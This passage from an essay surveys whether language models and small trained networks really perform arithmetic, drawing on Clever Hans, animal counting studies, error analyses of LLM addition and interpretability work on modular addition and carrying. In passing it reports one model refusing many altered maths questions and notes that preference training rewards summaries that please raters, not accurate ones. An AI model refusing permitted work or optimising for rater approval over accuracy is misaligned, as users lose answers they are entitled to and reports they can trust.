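On the other side, *Counting insects*, a 2018 review, describes bees that learned to look for food after passing a certain number of landmarks. It also reports that in a laboratory version that separated number from other cues, bees could manage up to four landmarks, even when the landmarks looked different. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, Gross, Pahl and colleagues (2009) trained bees to match patterns of two or three elements. The bees could then tell three from four without more training, but not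 four from five or even four from six.

MaBouDi and colleagues don't deny that animals can have a sense of number. In an earlier study of bumblebees, they tested all the visual cues they could think of at once and found no sign that the bees used them. They still allowed that the bees might have relied on how long it took to scan a display. Bees can probably respond to small numbers in some conditions, but I put much less weight on the claim that they add.

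### When behaviour drifts away from the reward

Hans did what von Osten rewarded, but by the wrong method. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, described a different problem in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). Their animals learned a trick, performed it well and then gradually stopped doing what earned the food.

One trick required a pig to pick up large wooden coins and drop them into a piggy bank. The pigs learned quickly and hurried at first, but after some weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about two metres, and it went hungry as a result. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box instead rubbed them together and dipped them in and out of the box without letting go.

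Pigs root for food, and raccoons rub and wash theirs. The Brelands used the term "instinctive drift" for the way such behaviours displaced trained ones, and they argued that a trainer can't use reward to teach an animal just any behaviour. Greater hunger made the drift worse, although it should have made the reward more effective.

Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to quantity*, found something similar with number. A chimpanzee chose between two amounts of food and received the amount she had *not* chosen. Neither she nor the other chimpanzee tested learned to point consistently at the smaller amount. But when numerals replaced the food, she immediately chose the smaller numeral and got the larger reward. She evidently had the knowledge the task required, and the sight of the food had kept her from using it.

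These cases suggest that a trained animal may be more than a collection of rewarded responses. A tester who saw only the trials with food might have concluded that the chimpanzee couldn't follow the rule.

### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it. He illustrated it with his fox terrier, Tony, who could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony push his head through the railings in one place after another until he happened to lift the latch, and then get slowly better at it. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

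Morgan's canon would have helped von Osten's admirers, but it is less helpful when a sceptic needs several simple explanations instead of one. For Sheba, a sceptic would need one rule for 1 + 3, another for 2 + 2 and a third for sums with zero, which is not obviously simpler than supposing that she counted. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't rule out a higher ability when there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

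The philosopher Cameron Buckner objects to how people apply the canon. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), he coined "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring animals against an exaggerated picture of human thought. A critic shows that an animal relied on an association or superficial cue and concludes that it lacks the ability, without asking whether people rely on the same thing. Buckner draws on David Hume, who held that the same explanation should cover animals and people when they behave alike.

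People's judgements of number support him. MaBouDi and colleagues cite an experiment by Leibovich and Henik in which adults compared groups of dots. The researchers made the size and spread of the dots useless as guides to number, but these cues still accounted for half of the variation in the adults' responses. If relying on such cues showed that a bee has no sense of number, it would show the same about these adults.

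The adults could also have counted the dots, which limits Buckner's objection. It is a reason to test people and animals under the same conditions, but not to call Hans's method arithmetic, since a child who tapped until the teacher looked up wouldn't be doing arithmetic either. Buckner has since made the same objection to how neural networks are judged, and it has the same limit there.

### How far does the comparison with language models go?

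When a shortcut gives the same totals as addition, developers who score a model's sums are in von Osten's position with Hans, because correct answers don't show how they were produced. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the horse's name to an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture.

But a model that adds can't use Hans's method, because he needed someone in front of him who knew when he should stop tapping. If a person types in a new sum of two twenty-digit numbers without comment, the question contains no cue to the answer, so any shortcut has to work from the digits themselves. The closest equivalent to Hans's cue is a hint in the question, such as a user saying he got 94 and asking the model to check.

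Animals also begin with a sense of quantity, which an untrained network lacks. *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex* describes an old system for estimating quantity that people share with other animals. It appears in monkeys and human infants without training. *The Evolutionary and Developmental Foundations of Mathematics* explains that single neurons in a macaque's brain respond most strongly to a particular number and less to numbers further away. When Livingstone's monkeys learned that a letter stood for 15 drops, they were probably attaching a new sign to a quantity they could already perceive. Their success is therefore weak evidence that reward alone can produce a grasp of number in a system that starts from random parameters.

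A language model has a different advantage, because its training text contains an enormous number of sums and explanations of how to do them. Sheba had no such help, and nobody had shown her the sum before she first saw a 1 and a 3 and chose 4. The same answer from a model proves almost nothing about whether it can add, because its training text is full of small sums. But a model that has processed thousands of accounts of carrying has had a much better chance than any animal to learn a general method.

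Drift applies less well to language models, because they have no instinct to root or wash food. But their habits from pretraining can interfere with a new instruction. GPT-4 has difficulty with sums in base 9 after training on so much text in base 10. This looks a little like the chimpanzee's difficulty with food, but the two may have different causes.

Clever Hans is a closer comparison for summarisation than for arithmetic, because preference training rewards a model for what pleases people. Von Osten knew the right answer when he raised his head, but a rater may not have checked the summary against its source.

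## How well do current models calculate, and how do they go wrong?

We can learn something about how a model handles digits from its wrong answers to new sums, because a new sum contains no cue like the ones Clever Hans used.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, a study from Google, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models on simple addition. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers and asked "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, the open model Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code. The instruction rules out steps in the reply, but not a hidden chain of thought before it. The marking was lenient, in that a reply counted as right if the correct sum appeared anywhere in it, even if the model then settled on another number.

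Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Bigger models generally did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Its remaining mistakes came when it didn't use code or copied the result wrongly.

Most of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns. One is the misalignment error, in which the model adds as if the digits of one number had shifted left or right. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that treats the first number as 5,555,550 gets 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted a mistake as a misalignment error if its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would match only about 0.002% of the time.

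The other pattern, a close-carry error, involves a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry into it. In 346 + 454 = 800, the tens column adds up to 10, so 1 carries to the hundreds. A model that misses this carry starts its answer with 7. In 345 + 454 = 799, the tens column adds up to 9, so nothing carries, but a model that carries anyway starts its answer with 8.

The two patterns account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These are shares of each model's mistakes, so they don't measure how often it makes them. Claude mostly made close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

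Misalignment seems to have a lot to do with how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer splits them into groups of three digits from the left, so the last group is shorter unless the number's length is a multiple of three. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate at those multiples. When Claude and GPT-4o misaligned a number, they most often moved it by three places, whereas the Gemini models, which appear to read digits one at a time, usually moved it by one. A model may add the misaligned numbers correctly, so its wrong answer is weak evidence about whether it can add.

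### A small risk at every carry

Bie and colleagues propose a simple account of the carrying errors. The model gets the other columns right, but at each close carry it has the same chance, p, of going wrong, regardless of what happened at the earlier ones. If a sum has n close carries, the probability of a completely correct answer is

P(correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

About 19% of the columns in random sums come to 9 or 10, so a 50-digit sum has some 9.5 close carries. With p = 0.02, the model would get about 83% of such sums right, since 0.98 to the power 9.5 is 0.83. Here are some other lengths and risks, chosen for illustration:

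| Risk at each close carry | 10 digits | 20 digits | 50 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99.6% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 2% | 96% | 93% | 83% | 68% |
| 10% | 82% | 67% | 37% | 14% |

A model that handles 98 close carries in every 100 correctly would therefore still get about a third of its 100-digit sums wrong.

To test the account, the researchers took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first carrying error. If every close carry has the same chance p of going wrong, the first error should come after exactly i correct carries with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. Gemma's errors followed this pattern closely and the other models' did so roughly, although several models were less likely to go wrong at the last close carry.

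If a model has the same chance of error at each step of a calculation, its accuracy falls gradually as the numbers get longer. A sudden drop in accuracy suggests instead that the model's procedure has stopped working. Barman and colleagues found such a drop in a small Llama model when the numbers were just longer than those it was trained on.

### Newer models and multiplication

The models in Bie and colleagues' test date from 2025 or earlier, and some later ones calculate much better. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check, gave models seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite only 10.

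No model solved the nine-digit problem in the May 2025 run, but the marking program had rounded the correct answer, so it could have marked an exact answer wrong. The sample is also so small that a model that got 2% of such problems wrong would still have about an even chance of a perfect score on 35 independent attempts. The product of two numbers as tidy as the last pair may well be in the training text.

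*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports accuracies on four-digit multiplication of 98.5% for GPT-5.5 and 96.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, apparently without written steps. The GPT-5.5 figure may be affected by selection effects.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, found a steep decline in several other models. They presented the same 10,000 multiplications as text, as images and, where possible, as audio. They measured each problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits, which gives 16 for 47 × 36, 64 for two four-digit numbers without zeros, and 100 for two five-digit ones.

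GPT-5.4's accuracy on typed problems, estimated from a fitted curve, was above 99% for three-digit numbers, about 68% for four-digit numbers and below 1% for five-digit numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in that range. It began to fail only at a difficulty of around 360, about that of two ten-digit numbers, but it wrote at least ten times as much as the other models to reach that level. The models could read the numbers almost perfectly in every format, so most of their errors came from the calculation.

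Balter and colleagues also use the formula with independent errors, but GPT-5.4's accuracy seems to fall too steeply for it. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes about 1.6 times as many digit-by-digit multiplications as multiplying two four-digit numbers. If each had the same risk of error, accuracy should fall from 68% to about 55%, but it falls below 1%. The curve is only a fit, but it suggests a sudden failure more than a gradual build-up of errors. GPT-5.4 may have written out too little working for the longer problems.

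### Everyday calculations

In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested five chatbots available in October 2025 on 500 practical questions about topics such as savings, health and physics. Accuracy ranged from 45.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, which makes online calculators and so has an interest in showing that chatbots calculate badly. The company's calculators also supplied the correct answers.

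The marking was strict, and 34.7% of the mistakes were in rounding or precision. For example, Gemini lost a mark for giving a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9. Other mistakes had little to do with arithmetic. When asked for the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy weighing 3 kg, DeepSeek assumed that the puppy had reached about a quarter of its adult weight. Omni's calculator uses a different rule of thumb, which divides the puppy's weight by its age in weeks and multiplies by 52.

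But a further 33.4% were plain calculation errors. In a lottery question, ChatGPT-5 had to work out how many ways there are to draw 6 balls from 76, and its answer was more than ten times too large.

### Changing the story

In a word problem, the model also has to decide what to calculate. Many tests use GSM8K, a public collection of school problems that may be in the training data. For a test called GSM-Symbolic, published in 2025, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these problems into templates and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions. When the researchers added an irrelevant clause to the problems, accuracy fell by up to 65%. They concluded that the models were matching patterns and not really reasoning.

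In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the first part with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which can make the arithmetic harder. After accounting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data. With only 100 original questions, a real drop could easily fail to reach significance, and all 20 models are small and no longer recent. Still, the drop on reworded problems is much weaker evidence against reasoning than it first appeared.

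Errors caused by irrelevant clauses are harder to explain away. If a problem asks what Janet earns from the eggs she sells and mentions that five of them are a little smaller than the rest, a model may subtract the five, even though size doesn't affect the answer. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, wrote new clauses of this kind because the original set had never been released. With these clauses added, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 78.0%, even when it wrote out its steps. A neutral clause containing the same number lowered accuracy by only about five points, so most of the drop came from the operation the clause seemed to call for. Qu and Gomes traced the failures to the stage at which the model chooses which operations to perform. In *DAGGER* (2026), small models trained to reason at length still scored 14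 to 20 points lower when problems included distracting details.

The strongest models lose much less accuracy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from the AIME, an American maths competition for school pupils, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for two small open models. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost about half, mainly because it refused to answer many of the altered questions.

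In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant context changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by no more than half a percentage point, but individual answers still flipped. Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out in the average, but they matter more than the average to someone asking a single question.

### Slips, faulty rules or no rule

In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many of children's subtraction mistakes come from faulty procedures that the children follow consistently. A common one is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Like Benny with his decimals, a child who does this is following a wrong procedure. She answers 26 for 52 − 38, because 8 − 2 is 6 and 5 − 3 is 2. A teacher who spots the fault can predict that she will answer 47 for 61 − 28 and get 58 − 32 right.

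The models' carrying errors look different, more like those of someone who knows the method and sometimes slips. Bie and colleagues' models got many of the columns that came to 9 right and others wrong, more or less at random. A model that had learned to carry whenever a column came to 9 would get every such column wrong.

The slips may gather at 9 and 10 because the model estimates whether the digits to the right are large enough to produce a carry. This is difficult when the sum is close to the boundary, since 45 + 54 is 99 and 46 + 54 is 100. For a person who adds in columns from the right, 4 + 5 is hardly more difficult than 4 + 4. But a model that writes its answer from the left has a reason to estimate, because it needs each carry before it has written the digits to the right. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes a recent theory of this kind, in which noise inside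 the network pushes a nearly correct estimate over the boundary between carrying and not carrying.

They found in their own experiment that multiplication goes wrong in another way. They gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications and looked most closely at Qwen3.5-2B, whose errors didn't cluster around carry boundaries. It got 56.4% of the answers right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The Llama and Gemma models didn't show this pattern, but they got so few answers right that it may have been hard to detect.

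Counting can produce similarly lopsided mistakes. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash had to count the items in long lists. On the longest lists of whole numbers, 32 of its 47 errors were exactly 100 too low, and most of the others still had the right last digit. When asked for only the last digit of the count, it was right 233 times out of 240, so it could still work out that digit after losing track of the hundreds.

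These patterns are hard to explain unless the models have some procedure for adding. A system that guessed wouldn't get most of a 50-digit sum right, and no table could hold the answers. But the procedure probably isn't the school method done carelessly, because it is least reliable at points where the school method has no special difficulty. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned a reliable way to add. That is fair to the models they tested, but it doesn't rule out an unreliable procedure, and some newer models evidently have more reliable ones.

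The case that a model has no procedure is stronger where its accuracy collapses, as it did for Barman and colleagues' models. Even then, the model may have a procedure that works only for inputs up to some length, though that would not be the general rule for arithmetic.

### Written steps and code

Models can score much higher when they write out their steps. On the ordinary versions of Qu and Gomes's problems, Llama-3.3-70B got 24.1% right when it had to answer directly and 95.0% when it wrote out the steps. The network was the same both times, but writing out the steps let it use intermediate results from its own text. Many people who understand multiplication couldn't do 4,821 × 7,396 in their heads, so a model's failure to do it without written steps is weak evidence that it doesn't understand multiplication.

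The steps can also introduce new errors. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes a model that listed nine numbers correctly but counted a 48 twice while adding them one at a time. Another answer gave 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 6 as 32 instead of 28, because the model added all eight numbers at once. If each step has an independent risk of error, the formula for carries also applies to steps, so a longer calculation is more likely to go wrong unless the model checks its work.

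A model that answers by writing code leaves the calculation to the computer, but it still has to choose what to calculate. When Długosz and colleagues had models answer with a short program, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference. However, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found code less robust than written steps on reworded school problems. If the model misreads the question and writes the wrong program, the computer runs it anyway, whereas a model that reasons in words may still detect the mistake. Irrelevant details in a question can therefore still cause errors even when the arithmetic is exact.

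### Proofs and long sums

Language models have meanwhile produced results in research mathematics. Bolton and colleagues mention some conjectures of Paul Erdős and a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published on that problem in September 2026. As Bie and colleagues point out, people learn arithmetic first and build advanced mathematics on it, so it is surprising that a system could do advanced mathematics but struggle with arithmetic.

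Some of the surprise comes from comparing different models under different conditions. The models that failed on long sums were 2025 models that had to give only the answer. A proof may take pages of written working, and it seldom contains a 50-digit sum. Models are much less impressive at competition mathematics when they can't write out their steps. *Think Fast* (2026) reports a normalised score of 34.1% for GPT-5.4 under that condition, compared with 17.8% for GPT-4o.

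The work on Erdős's conjectures that Bolton and colleagues cite also used formal proof search, in which a computer program checks every step of a proof. A model can then fail many times, as long as one attempt passes the check.

Checking is important because small risks of error accumulate over the steps of a proof, as they do in a sum. If each step had an independent 2% risk of error, a 200-step proof would be right less than 2% of the time. Models that produce long, correct proofs must either make far fewer mistakes per step or find and repair them. A model that writes down only the answer to a 50-digit sum has no written steps to check.

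## Can training on right answers alone teach a network a rule of arithmetic?

A model's wrong answers are only indirect evidence of how it adds. In a small network that does nothing but arithmetic, researchers can sometimes work out the whole procedure from the network's parameters. Such a network also tests the sceptical argument more cleanly than a chatbot does, because its training data can consist entirely of questions and right answers, with no textbooks or explanations of carrying.

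The best-understood case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 makes 3, because the count starts again after 12. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a clock with 113 hours.

### From memorising to generalising

Nanda and colleagues trained a small one-layer network to add two numbers on a 113-hour clock, which allows 113 × 113 = 12,769 different sums. They used 30% of the sums, about 3,800, for training and kept the rest for testing. The network received two numbers and an equals sign, and was scored only on its answer. It went through the training sums 40,000 times.

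The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low for thousands of passes. After about 10,000 passes, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers now call late jumps like this grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported them in *Grokking*, and found that smaller training sets need more training.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished procedure was, they could go back to earlier stages of training, remove that procedure or everything except it, and see how much worse the network did. This showed three phases:

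| Passes through the data | Accuracy on training sums | Accuracy on new sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Rises to 100% | Low | It stores the answers |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | 100% | Low | A general procedure forms and gradually takes over |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | 100% | Rises to nearly 100% | The stored answers fade |

The network learned gradually, even though its accuracy jumped suddenly. A tester who tried new sums after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised its answers, although the general procedure was largely in place by then. Millière and Rathkopf warn that a model can fail despite having the competence, and that happened here because the leftover memorised answers outweighed the right ones.

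The network's stored answers already gave it a perfect score, so training on right answers alone would not have pushed it to replace them with a general procedure. But Nanda and colleagues also used weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a network's parameters a little at every step. This makes solutions that need large parameters harder to maintain, and storing thousands of separate answers needs larger parameters than the general procedure does. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised. Right answers were therefore not quite enough, although weight decay contains no information about addition.

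The long delay isn't essential either. Nanda and colleagues found that it disappeared when they gave the network enough of the sums to train on. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also eliminated the delay for arithmetic and produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules.

### Adding angles

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. They add up to 450 degrees, and subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 90, which is 3 o'clock.

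The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which fix a point on a circle. Adding the cosines of two angles doesn't give the cosine of their sum, so the network has to combine them in the way that pupils learn in trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers and w is the angle for one hour. For 7 + 8, the cosines are about −0.87 and −0.5, and the sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first line gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees.

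The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. For 7 + 8, the answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network widens the gap by using several circles at once, each with a different angle per hour. Suppose our 12-hour clock had a second circle on which each hour is 150 degrees. On that circle 2 and 4 score −0.87, which cancels their scores from the first circle. The right answer now has a total of 2, and the best wrong answers, 1 o'clock and 5 o'clock, have a total of 1 each. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles.

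They tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. The network did no better than chance without the five circles' contribution, but removing everything else cut its average penalty by 70%, so the rest had only been adding noise. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account of two-layer networks, in which weight decay gradually prunes the circles that the final solution doesn't need.

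Nobody had given the network any information about circles or cosines. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents it as a case study in how a network learns an algorithm, and Beckmann and Queloz base their idea of principled understanding on the same network.

It is still a narrow sort of addition. The network cannot receive the number 113 or anything larger, so nobody can test whether its method would extend to longer numbers. It also doesn't need the idea that 8 is more than 7, because on a clock you can get from either to the other by going forwards. The numbers 0 and 1 aren't even next to each other on any of its five circles, so a network like this could never check a sum by estimating.

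### The clock and the pizza

Not every network finds this method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many networks to add on a 59-hour clock. Some added angles, which the researchers call the clock method. Others used a method nobody had described before, which the researchers call the pizza method.

The pizza method also places the two numbers on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 2 is at 45 degrees. The point halfway between 7 and 8 is directly opposite, at 225 degrees. The point halfway between 4 and 11 is near the centre, again at 45 degrees. All three pairs add up to 3 on the clock, and their halfway points are on one straight line through the centre. Every other total has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the halfway point is on, as if it had cut the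 circle into thin slices.

This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the totals are 8 and 10. A 59-hour clock has no exact opposites, but near-opposites cause the same problem. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one pizza network to a single circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right. With all six circles it got 100%, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

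The network's design determined which method it used. The clock method adds angles, which requires multiplication, and attention layers can multiply. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which the other layers can compute easily. When the researchers increased the strength of attention, networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones arranged their numbers in circles.

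McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that this variety is mostly superficial. They compare the networks' common method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. For example, you could find 7 + 8 on a 12-hour clock by using the total's remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves no remainder, so the answer must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 3, so the answer must be 3, 7 or 11. The answer is therefore 3, the only number on both lists.

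A prime number such as 59 can't be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues claim that the networks do something similar but approximate. Each artificial neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on one circle, and the right answer is where the groups from all the circles overlap. They predicted from this theory that the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and their experiments agreed. When they replaced neurons with the simple waves described by the theory, accuracy generally held up in networks of one to four layers. Their findings may be compatible with Zhong and colleagues' figure of 34%, because they judged networks by what the neurons respond to, whereas that figure is about how the input numbers are arranged.

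The clock and the pizza could both be addition, just as people can add with columns, with an abacus or by counting on their fingers. Right outputs can't be enough to show that a network adds, since a table of stored sums gives them too. But if the inner steps have to match a person's, perhaps neither network adds.

Whatever explains a network's right answers to new sums can reasonably count as addition. Each network was trained on some of the sums and got the others right because its circles capture how all the sums are related. This is true of both the clock and the pizza, whereas a table made from 30% of the sums would have no answers for the remaining 70%. By this standard, the complete network does addition, but the single-circle pizza does not quite do so, because it systematically fails on some sums.

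### Carrying

Unlike sums on a clock, ordinary addition can involve carrying. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analysed a one-layer network trained to add and found that it worked on each column in a separate stream. It was right about 99% of the time but couldn't do one rare kind of sum. For 555 + 446, it answered 901 instead of 1,001.

The network's procedure explains the mistake. The ones digits add up to 11, so the network carried 1 into the tens, got 10 and wrote 0. But it based the carry into the hundreds on the two tens digits alone. These add up to 9, so it carried nothing. Using only the column immediately to the right is enough for nearly all sums.

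Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, then trained 46 slightly larger networks and worked out how the accurate ones deal with such cascades. The networks sort each column into one of three classes:

- if the digits come to 10 or more, the column carries;
- if they come to 8 or less, it doesn't;
- if they come to exactly 9, it depends on the column to the right.

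In 555 + 448, the hundreds add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the tens. The tens also add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the ones. The ones add up to 13, so all three columns carry and the total is 1,003. The network writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out all the carries before it writes anything. Different parts of the network add the digits in each column, classify the column by its sum, and work out how carries pass from one column to the next. This procedure is exact, although schools don't teach it.

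Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. The 27 of these that could add all had the same basic set of parts, though not in the same places. One network for five-digit sums retained 94% of its accuracy when the researchers disabled all but 48 of its 152 parts. When the 48 were chosen at random, it got nothing right. In the four networks they studied most closely, switching a single carry changed exactly the digit it should have. With about ten million parameters, the networks couldn't have stored the answers to all ten billion sums of two five-digit numbers.

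Training scored only the digits of the answer, but Quirke and colleagues chose the sums carefully. The longest cascades turn up only about three times in 10,000 random ten-digit sums, so the researchers altered 60% of the training examples to include more hard cases, such as columns whose digits add up to 9. In an earlier, smaller design, extra cascades had made training faster but hadn't reduced the final error, so the researchers had to add a second layer.

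Each of these networks handles numbers of one length. They show that a network can learn to carry correctly across 13 columns, but not that it could handle a 14th, where Barman and colleagues' models failed. Subtraction was also harder to learn from scratch, and only two of the seven networks trained solely on subtraction met the same standard.

### Why multiplication stalls

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers in three different ways:

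| Training | What the score covered | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The digits of the answer | Under 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | Steps and answer at first, only the answer by the end | 100% |
| One added signal | The digits of the answer and a running total for each | 99% |

In the second method, the training examples included the intermediate results, which for 12 × 34 would be 48, 360 and their total, 408. With each pass through the data, the researchers deleted a little more from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer were left. By the end, the network had learned to do the work internally, without writing any steps.

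The network trained in the standard way got about 81% of individual digits right. It quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the answer, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four in between. A network with 12 layers did no better.

The middle digits are difficult because each depends on several single-digit products and a carry. To find the hundreds digit of 8,331 × 5,015, you need three products, 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18. Adding the 1 carried from the tens makes 19, so you write 9 and carry 1. The thousands digit needs four products and another carry, which itself depends on every column to the right.

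The network that had learned from written steps coped with this by storing its partial products. Its first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their product at earlier positions in the text. To write each digit of the answer, the second layer collected what it needed from those positions. The network also represented the ten digits in an orderly way, with the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of another, an arrangement closely related to the circles in Nanda and colleagues' network. The network that failed had no such pattern. When the researchers changed one digit of a question, the middle digits of its answer often didn't change as they should have.

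Standard training improves a network in small steps, each of which has to reduce the penalty. Bai and colleagues think it failed to find this arrangement because the network got stuck at a point from which no small step helped. One plausible reason is that storing a product is useless until another part of the network collects it, and collecting is useless until a product is stored. The added signal gets round this by training the network to produce the running total, 19 in the example, which determines both the digit and the carry. Gathering the right products then reduces the penalty even before the network can write the right digit.

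The wolf and husky classifier scored well in training, but the multiplication network scored badly throughout. Training on right answers alone failed to find a perfect procedure, even though the other training methods proved that the same small network could hold one, and the right answers distinguished it from the faulty one.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the idea that multiplication is hard because it depends on digits that are far apart. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighbouring digits. Wei laid out the products of binary digits on a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to carry out one step at a time, using only adjacent cells. After training on numbers of up to six binary digits, the network made no mistakes on a sample of numbers with 4,096 binary digits (over 1,200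 decimal digits).

That result is remarkable, but the network had a lot of help. The grid already contained every partial product, and training supplied the correct next step, not just the final answer. So the result supports Wei's claim that the difficulty depends on how the problem is laid out, but it is little evidence of what a network can learn from answers alone.

Wei gave the same grid and training to five networks of other designs, including the type on which language models are based. All five learned to predict a single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids, so their training scores did not predict how they would perform on this task.

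### When does training find the rule?

These experiments support the sceptic's premise that training tends to end at whatever procedure is easy to reach. But the premise does little to support the sceptic's conclusion, because which procedure is easy to reach depends on the network's design and training. A bit of weight decay made a general rule easier to maintain than a list of answers. Stronger attention led networks to learn the clock procedure instead of the pizza. Training on extra cascades and adding a second layer turned a procedure that was right 99% of the time into one that was almost always right. To learn multiplication, a network needed a signal about the intermediate steps.

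Training on right answers alone is therefore sometimes enough to teach a network a rule of arithmetic, provided that the examples cover the hard cases and the network has a suitable design. Researchers have examined the inner workings of networks trained on clock sums and found a general method, so training on outputs can produce more than an imitation of addition.

The particular procedures may not apply to large language models at all. Nanda and colleagues' network had one task and made thousands of passes over the same few sums, whereas a language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else, from text it mostly sees only once. The researchers note that larger models use more and larger circuits, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work even for a tiny network.

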